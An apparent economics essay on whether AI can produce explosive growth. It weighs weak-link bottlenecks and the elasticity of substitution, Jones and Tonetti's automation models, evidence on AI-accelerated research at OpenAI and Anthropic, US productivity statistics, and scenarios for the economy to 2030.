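Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinite software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Unlimited output of tasks worth half of GDP would double it. A very large speed-up has almost the same effect as an infinite one. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size. With equal income shares and an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 0.5, it would grow by a factor of 1.98.

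Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general formula, in which GDP rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε)).

| Tasks in unlimited supply | Share of income | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 2 percent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33 percent | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half the economy | 50 percent | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
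| Everything but a twentieth | 95 percent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

When ε reaches 1, the gain is infinite even if the share is tiny.

These figures leave out what displaced workers and equipment could produce elsewhere. If they move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, GDP rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). With ε at 0.5, infinite software then raises GDP by 4 percent instead of 2, and automating half the economy quadruples GDP instead of doubling it. A programmer may not make a good electrician, so the actual gain is probably somewhere in between. New investment would add more, but the gain is finite as long as some essential tasks remain scarce.

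### Is ε really below 1?

Jones and Tonetti set ε at 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures should overstate ε, because firms can replace labour by automating more tasks as well as by changing the mix of tasks.

Computers provide a second piece of evidence. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of American business income rose to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper. The share also depends on how many tasks computers do, so a sustained rise would be an early sign that AI is removing weak links.

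ε may not stay where it is, though. A hospital that gets unlimited free diagnoses but no extra nurses will at first treat hardly any more patients. Over ten or twenty years it could monitor people at home, catch illnesses earlier and need fewer nurses for each patient. People have a strong reason to reorganise work in this way, because whatever remains scarce becomes expensive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts more generally that parameters estimated from the past forty years will stay the same under AI. ε wouldn't have to reach 1 to make a large difference. By the table above, a rise from 0.3 to 0.75 turns the gain from automating all cognitive work from 19 percent into 240 percent.

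### What did past automation contribute?

In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, firms give each task to a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. They automate a task when the machine's cost falls to the worker's, so they save nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. If the machine improves 3.6 percent a year faster than the worker, it will do twice as much as the worker for the same money 20 years after the switch.

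No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They had it list at least 100 essential tasks in an industry, such as engine assembly in car making, and estimate how automated each task was in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

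Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a task they weren't already doing in 1950. Growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower, a loss of about 1 percentage point from a rate of 1.2 percent a year. The tasks machines didn't do would have been weak links, limiting how much better machines could raise output. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

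The 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was only half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum advantage over workers shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and there is almost nothing to lose by freezing automation. The figure also drops to 57 percent with ε at 0.1 instead of 0.3. The tasks had to exist both in 1950 and today, so the list excludes work that new technology has created since then. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error.

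If the finding is roughly right, AI that only gets better at what computers already do will add little to growth. To add much, it has to keep taking over tasks that people do now.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. They set β at 3 and ran two versions of the model.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would have been at constant growth. In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast relative to workers as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

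Each version has three variants, which differ in what happens to the last few tasks. Machines may eventually do everything, or do almost everything while the human share shrinks towards zero, or never be able to do the last 3 percent. In the slow version, the three paths look the same for 75 years. After that, full automation leads to a singularity. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks. We could therefore learn very little from growth over the next few decades about which path we were on.

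The model also assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year for ever. This matters a great deal in the middle variant, where the human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero. In the slow version, each 1 percent improvement leads to a further improvement of Φ = 0.95 percent. Long-run growth in income per person is then

Φn / (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1 percent / 0.05 = 19 percent a year,

where n is population growth. With a constant population, n is zero and so is long-run growth. The fade would be very slow, since Φ is so close to 1. A rough version of the model with a single equation has growth falling from 2 percent to 1.8 percent over a century. On the other hand, Jones and Tonetti's own approximation for Φ gives about 1.3 if ε is 0.5 instead of 0.3, and growth then explodes even without population growth. Their slow scenario sits so near the threshold that modest changes in its assumptions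 lead to either extreme.

The authors warn that their numbers may change, and several already have.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 slides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 | essentially all | 87 percent | – |
| Machines' yearly advantage over workers | at least 5 points | at least 3 points | – |
| Income in 2060 compared with constant growth, slow version | 19 percent higher | 13 percent higher | 15 percent higher |
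| Growth in 2040, fast version | – | just under 10 percent | 13 percent |

The January figures come from an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, and the May figures from slides by Jones. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk, put automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". The value of ε has probably changed too. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which automating half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, which fits an ε of 0.2. Despite these changes, growth has consistently sped up slowly in the first version and quickly in the second. The conclusion that weak links delay an explosion therefore seems more reliable than any of the dates.

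### Would AI follow the old pattern?

Past machines each did one job or a few, so someone had to invent a combine harvester for threshing and a different machine for typing. A system that can learn nearly any task might automate the remaining weak links much faster than 1.7 percent a year. The data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, makes this argument about robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that ε hardly matters once no essential task needs a person.

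That is largely right. Tasks would still depend on one another, but factories could make more of whichever machine was scarce, which isn't possible with workers such as electricians. The date is much less certain. The investor bases it mainly on how quickly AI has improved at cognitive tasks, and assumes this pace will carry over to physical ones. Software can practise millions of times in an afternoon, but a construction robot has to be built first and then has to work with real materials.

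Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has new ideas improve machines at every task together, whereas actual companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it would be most profitable. He also suggests counting AI agents as a separate, fast-growing workforce. This removes bottlenecks only in tasks the agents can do, such as programming, and not in tasks like teaching kindergarten.

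Coey's most useful suggestion may be that people and AI will often do bottleneck tasks together, whereas the model assigns each task entirely to one or the other. A nurse with a good AI assistant might care for more patients even if nobody automates nursing. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, long-run growth equals the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If AI raised that rate from 0.5 to 2 percent a year, growth would settle at its current pace instead of close to stagnation. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

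Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth passes 30 percent a year once machines do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The default setting corresponds to an ε of about 0.6, but growth usually still accelerates sharply with much tighter bottlenecks.

This is consistent with the arithmetic of weak links. With ε at 0.6, unlimited output of tasks worth 60 percent of GDP eventually multiplies GDP about tenfold if the displaced workers find equally productive work. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would take about nine years to grow that much, after which growth would drop back. So weak links can rule out a singularity and still allow a decade of explosive growth. Much depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks. Epoch AI itself considers some of its simulated growth too fast to be plausible.

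### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that a textbook growth model can easily turn this into an economic explosion. They nevertheless consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It would require, they argue, that all of the following hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
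2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

The first condition is hard to meet. At 16.6 percent growth a year, people become ten times as rich in 15 years. Under the weak-links arithmetic, with ε at 0.5, that requires unlimited output of tasks that account for 90 percent of today's income. The share falls to 68 percent if displaced workers are equally productive elsewhere. With ε at 0.3, it is 80 percent even if displaced workers are equally productive elsewhere. Extra investment would lower these shares somewhat.

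The second condition can fail even when automation succeeds. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on whatever remains scarce. William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Moll and Imas suggest that the money could go to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value because of who provides them.

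The third condition returns to the problem of weak demand, which worried Hansen and Summers. If machines replace workers, more income goes to the machines' owners, who may save much of it. The economist Diane Coyle complains in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that most studies of AI look only at supply, and that few ask what the extra productivity will be for. She cites a scenario by the AI company Anthropic with growth of 15.4 percent a year and unemployment of 12 percent overall and 18 percent among cognitive workers. Weak demand could interrupt a boom, but it is less likely to hold growth down permanently, because governments can redistribute income and owners can spend their savings on more machines.

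Cyberattacks matter because, when production has weak links, losing software can reduce GDP by much more than adding software can raise it. If ε is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by 2 percent, while losing nine tenths of all software would reduce it by 15 percent. If ε is 0.3, the same loss would reduce GDP by about half. Jones likewise warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since breaking one link can be enough to cause harm.

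The fifth condition looks unnecessary for double-digit growth, since fully automating production would be enough, as in Growiec's model. Explosive technology would be needed for the growth rate to keep rising, or if production were only partly automated. The list is therefore too strict as a set of requirements, but more convincing as a list of things that could go wrong. The first two conditions alone make a rapid jump to 10 percent growth doubtful.

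### Obstacles that cost time

Power is the most visible shortage. AI investment is already driving up demand for data centres and power infrastructure (Estevao 2026, *AI Can Lift Global Growth*). Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* reports that GE Vernova, one of three companies that make about 85 percent of gas turbines, aims to build 20 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 by 2028. Another of the three, Mitsubishi Heavy, plans to double its output in two years.

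These plans, though large compared with the needs of AI, are tiny compared with those of an exploding economy. For humanity's energy use to grow by 20 percent a year, the world would have to add 4,000 gigawatts in the first year, about 200 times GE Vernova's target. If turbine output doubled every two years, it would take about 15 years to rise 200-fold. Solar panels and better efficiency would shorten that time. Since machines can build power stations, a shortage of energy delays growth rather than stopping it, at least until the economy nears physical limits.

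Experiments take time as well. *Link post interesting shallow round up of reasons to be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an example in which research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. AI can take over the summaries, but the next paper still can't be finished until the pipetting is done and an ethics board has approved the work.

Waiting times can slow growth a lot. Suppose an economy would grow by 30 percent a year if every improvement immediately helped to produce the next one. If each improvement first needed five years of testing and approval, growth would drop to about 14.5 percent, and with ten years to about 10.5 percent. A fixed minimum wait also rules out a singularity in the strict sense, because output today then depends on what the economy could do years ago, which was finite, but the growth rate could still rise without bound.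 Not every improvement has to wait so long, since programmers can test software in minutes and accurate simulations could replace some physical trials.

Organisations and laws change slowly too, and Conversable Economist suggests that they can be weak links. Jones's May slides cite self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a 2005 race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. A rule that reserves certain tasks for people, such as signing a prescription, has the same effect as if those tasks couldn't be automated. With ε at 0.5, reserving tasks that earn 5 percent of income would cap the gain from automating everything else at 20-fold. But governments can repeal such rules, and the pressure to repeal them grows with the amount of output lost. A regulatory limit would probably last only if most large economies kept it.

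Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about explosive growth in 2023. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a sceptical response from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls their work useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu points to the accelerations that came with farming and industry as precedents for fast growth. He adds that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10 percent a year. Their experience shows that construction, training and bureaucracy need not hold an economy to 2 percent growth, but it doesn't show how fast anyone can invent, because these countries could copy existing factories and buy foreign machines.

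### Limits that could last

Automation can produce more power stations but not more land or minerals. Suppose land and minerals earn a tenth of income and every other input becomes unlimited. GDP can then rise at most 2.7-fold if ε is 0.3, tenfold if it is 0.5, and a thousandfold if it is 0.75.

That ceiling holds only for a given level of technology. Better seeds produce more food from the same field, and new materials can replace scarce ones. Landowners receive a much smaller share of income in rich countries than they did in farming societies, which suggests that new ideas have so far eased resource scarcity faster than growth has worsened it. Physical limits must eventually stop this progress, but perhaps only at incomes far above today's.

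People's desire for human company is harder to overcome with new technology. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that once machines supply most goods cheaply, people will spend a growing share of their money in a "relational sector", where the value of a service is inseparable from the person who provides it. A robot might play the violin flawlessly, but it can't satisfy an audience that wants to hear a person play. He compares the shift to the one that moved 40 percent of American workers off farms.

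The next table shows an economy in which ε is 0.5, and such services start at 10 percent of spending and never change in quantity. Machines produce everything else, and their output grows by 20 percent a year.

| Year | Growth of GDP | GDP (start = 1) | Share of spending on human services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18 percent | 1 | 10 percent |
| 10 | 11 percent | 4.1 | 41 percent |
| 20 | 3.3 percent | 8.1 | 81 percent |
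| 30 | 0.6 percent | 9.6 | 96 percent |

Growth is explosive by today's standards for a decade and close to zero after three decades. By year 30, people have more than 200 times as many machine-made goods as at the start, and GDP has almost stopped growing because they care little about having more. Few would call this a disaster. Moll and Imas add that GDP may miss some of AI's effect on people's welfare, so measured growth could understate the improvement.

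How much this limit restricts growth depends on tastes that nobody has measured. Many people already prefer a cash machine to a bank clerk, and children who grow up with capable robots may want less human service than their parents. The supply of human service can also increase as people leave automated jobs. If ten times as many people provided it, the limit on GDP would be ten times as high. With a constant population, though, that increase could happen only once, and if population declined, the limit would fall too.

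## Is AI speeding up research and output yet?

AI has sped up software research at leading AI companies and solved long-open problems in mathematics, but American productivity is still growing at about its usual pace. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. Larger gains may still be coming, or work that AI can't do may be holding them back, but it is too early to tell which.

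### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks how its own researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often these agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
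| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and agents do 46 percent of them without taking up researchers' time, each researcher gets 1.85 times as much done. The same formula gives 1.3 for March. These estimates are generous because the percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed since March. Passing a test is also easier than doing useful work. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of short updates from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, the people who maintain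 software projects would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass a standard automated test.

Agent use has grown much faster than success rates. The median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices, and $2,400 a day in October. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace. OpenAI cautions that such increases can have several causes, including a switch to more expensive models. In August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier edition published in September. If an agent's day were worth a researcher's day, the company's effective research input would have quadrupled.

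Researchers' answers suggest a much smaller gain. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team to keep the agents. A team of 60 with agents is therefore worth about as much as a team of 100 without them, so agents multiply each researcher's work by about 1.67 (1/0.6). By that measure, an agent's day is worth about a fifth of a researcher's day.

A 1.67-fold gain would still matter a great deal if it spread to all research. With β at 3 and a constant number of researchers, it would provide enough growth in research input to keep ideas growing at 1 percent a year for 17 years. So far, though, the figure applies to one company whose researchers work mostly on software.

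### Has Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI.

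In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have more than doubled researchers' output. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

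Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling the pace takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about 12 times.

The answer is very sensitive to the weight of experiments. If labour counts for a third instead of a half, the required gain in labour is between 2³ and 3³, or 8- to 27-fold. OpenAI's survey implies a much smaller speed-up. With labour counting for half, a 1.67-fold gain in labour speeds up the search for methods by 29 percent and total progress by only 15 to 20 percent. The companies may differ, but people are also poor judges of their own productivity, and they probably answer more carefully when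 asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a gain of more than twofold per researcher. If people used to spend half their time coding, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double their code before running out of time for the other work. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that code can partly replace other work. It could also mean that the extra code is worth less. One reader of Kwa's argument reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

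AI assistance isn't the only explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic either. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had their own roughly twofold speed-up that year, when agents were too weak to have caused it. It came with reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be the same change arriving later. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, which is consistent with this explanation for the start of the speed-up. But it thinks AI now accounts for most of the faster pace, though its reasons are redacted.

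### A sudden drop in loss

Another measurement comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

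Faster progress in loss would fit a large rise in effective research input, but it may instead be a catch-up after unusually slow years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with more computing power. In that case, progress should be averaged over the whole period, and the average rate is only about twice the earlier one.

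In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Two broad indices of what models can do show no matching break in 2026, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. The loss data are therefore weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, though they count against the idea that progress is running out.

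### Proofs, and fields that need laboratories

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of AI doing research from start to finish. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. It was one result of a larger effort in which OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 percent.

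On problems like these, effective research input now depends more on computing power than on the number of mathematicians. A company can run the same model on thousands of problems and keep only the proofs that pass. This works because proofs are easy to check and nothing has to happen in the physical world. Software largely shares both advantages, since a program can be run and tested within minutes.

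In medicine, materials and much of engineering, physical testing limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and ten years to test. Even instant design would only cut the total from twelve years to ten. Finding drug candidates that fail less often could matter more than designing them faster, but researchers would still need trials to learn whether the candidates are better. Engineers also have to test a new alloy or turbine under real heat and wear before anyone relies on it.

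AI progress itself has been uneven for a similar reason. Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of the four capability measures it examined, a set of programming puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. METR looked at whether discoveries have sped up in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, all fields where results are easy to count.

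How much a productivity gain in a few fields adds to total research depends on how easily research in those fields can replace research in others. Suppose AI makes a tenth of the world's research ten times as productive. Total effective research input rises by 90 percent if the fields are perfect substitutes, but by only 10 percent if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

### American output and productivity

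The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that American output per hour outside farming and government grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked didn't change.

| Period | Growth of output per hour, annual rate |
| --- | --- |
| Since 1947 | 2.2 percent |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 percent |
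| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 percent |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9 percent |

A single quarter's productivity figure is mostly noise. The first estimate for the same quarter was 3.6 percent, and the first estimate for the quarter before was 1.4 percent, according to Newsroom America. About half of the year's gain came in its last three months. Growth over the year was faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since 2019, and AI agents could do little useful work for most of that time. Unless productivity growth would otherwise have slowed, AI can't yet have added more than a few tenths of a percentage point to it.

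Output per hour in manufacturing fell 0.1 percent over the year and has grown only 0.3 percent a year since 2019. AI hasn't ended this weakness, though it didn't cause it either, since output per hour barely grew in the previous cycle.

Some of the 2.4 percent growth in output per hour probably comes from extra equipment. If capital earns a third of income and capital per hour grows by 3 percent a year, that growth adds 1 percentage point, leaving at most 1.4 points for TFP growth. Official TFP figures are published only once a year, so any change will show up in them late.

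Data centre construction also makes it harder to judge AI's effect on output from GDP growth. Building a data centre counts towards GDP whether or not its computers turn out to be useful. If spending on data centres rose from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, it would add about 1 percentage point to growth, less whatever was spent on imported chips. If spending then stayed at 2 percent, this direct boost would disappear. Growth from construction therefore shows that companies expect AI to be profitable, but gives little evidence of whether AI has been.

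Hours worked have grown by 0.4 percent a year since 2019, but workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

### Could a J-curve hide the gains?

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a powerful technology might at first not raise measured productivity, because firms have to reorganise before they can use it well and the national accounts mostly don't count reorganisation as investment.

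Suppose an insurer with 1,000 clerks moves 100 of them from handling claims to redesigning the work around AI. The insurer handles 10 percent fewer claims with the same staff, so its productivity appears to fall, even though those 100 clerks are building something valuable. Once they finish, each clerk handles more claims, and productivity appears to jump without any recorded investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips below its old path and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

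The idea is plausible, but there is a limit to how much it can hide. While reorganisation is under way,

measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly rise in the share of work spent on reorganising.

If true growth were 5 percent but measured growth only 2.4 percent, the share of work going into reorganisation would have to rise by 2.6 percentage points every year. After four years it would exceed a tenth of all work, which surveys of how employees spend their time should easily detect. A J-curve could hide a gain of half a percentage point for several years, but not a growth explosion.

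A fair test of the J-curve would set a deadline in advance, because otherwise its supporters can explain any disappointing year by saying that the payoff is still ahead. If firms that reorganised around AI in 2026 are no more productive five years later than similar firms that waited, and their spending on reorganisation has levelled off, the J-curve does not describe AI's effect on productivity. Well-managed firms may adopt AI early but would have done well without it, so the best comparisons would come from firms or branches that got the same system at different times for accidental reasons.

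### Delay or weak links?

For now, delay is enough to explain the gap. At OpenAI, which builds the agents, their total running time first exceeded human working time in June 2026, and the latest productivity figures end in September. Even if effective research input had doubled worldwide by then, the idea production function with λ = 1 implies that TFP growth would rise only from about 1 percent to 2 percent. New ideas also take years to reach factories and hospitals.

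But weak links would produce the same figures, because even unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent if other tasks did not change. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next.

| Statistic | If the gains are only delayed | If weak links hold them back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity of firms that adopt AI early | keeps pulling ahead after they reorganise | rises a little, then levels off |
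| Share of income spent on AI as it gets cheaper | rises | falls |
| Relative pay for work AI can't do | changes little in the long run | keeps rising |
| Researchers' time on tasks agents fail at | shrinks as agents improve | takes up most of the week |

The record-low labour share is slight evidence that AI's effect on growth is delayed rather than absent. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, machines that improve without taking over new tasks earn a shrinking share of income, so the labour share should rise if automation has stalled. But higher profits can also lower the labour share, and we can't tell from one low reading whether automation or profits caused it.

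Evidence from AI companies may provide an answer before the national accounts do. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, with computing power possibly mattering more too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. At OpenAI, agents do worst at writing the code that runs its models, with a success rate of 25 percent, compared with 79 percent in monitoring. If the lower rate rises towards 79 percent, that weak link was temporary. If it stays low while spending on agents keeps doubling, weak links are already limiting research in the field where AI has the most advantages.

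## How do forecasters weigh stagnation against acceleration?

Most forecasters expect neither stagnation nor a growth explosion in the next few decades. The typical economist in the largest recent survey expects American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, though a few people have bet large sums that growth will reach 15 percent in a single year. Most AI forecasts end well before world population peaks, so hardly anyone has compared the two risks over the same period.

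### To 2030: Anthropic's three scenarios

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate what different assumptions about AI would mean for the American economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper. AI in their model affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of American workers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. To a good approximation,

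The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI is approximately labour's share of income, times the share of workers' tasks that AI can do, times the share of those tasks for which people use it, times the gain per task.

The gain per task is a natural logarithm, so 0.8 means AI makes a task 2.2 times as productive. Labour's share of income starts at 60 percent.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
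| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of workers' tasks AI can do in 2030 | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | 0.7 percent higher | 3.1 percent higher | 13.4 percent higher |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32.4 percent higher |
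| GDP growth in 2030 (2.0 percent without AI) | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |

For the extreme scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 14.4 percent, close to the full simulation. GDP rises more than TFP because AI makes investment more profitable, which leads to more capital. The amount of extra capital depends on how readily investors supply it. With an elasticity of capital supply of 1 instead of 3, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21 percent instead of 32 percent.

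AI's economic effect depends as much on adoption as on ability. Korinek told Michigan Public, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), that amazing AI would have no economic effect if nobody used it. He and his co-authors estimate that people now use AI for about 10 percent of the tasks it could do. If that share never rose, the AI abilities in the extreme scenario would add only 2.4 percent to total factor productivity (TFP).

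Faster research contributes very little by 2030 because ideas accumulate too slowly to matter much in four years. The economists set β at 3.1 and λ at 1, and even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. The model also leaves out any feedback from research to AI's own abilities, so it can't produce a singularity. According to Anthropic's web page *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The economists included that improvement in their inputs rather than deriving it, so the model can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

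Growth of 15 percent a year also couldn't last long in this economy. Cognitive workers earn about 37 percent of all income. Unlimited cognitive work would multiply GDP by 1.6 under the weak-links arithmetic, or by about 2.6 if displaced workers were equally productive elsewhere. Growth at that rate would use up even the larger gain in six or seven years. New investment would extend the boom, but only robots could keep it going for decades, and the model leaves them out. This is the main reason the scenarios stop at 2030.

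Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and say that current data can't rule out any of them. According to Anthropic, some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understates what is already visible. The scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Brown (2026) reports in *How AI might reshape the economy* that Anthropic's economists nevertheless think the next year or two could show which one the economy is following, unless a recession or another shock hides the signs.

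### Does the public expect 5 percent growth?

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked which of eight tasks AI would do as well as a skilled professional by 2030, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of the eight tasks. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time.

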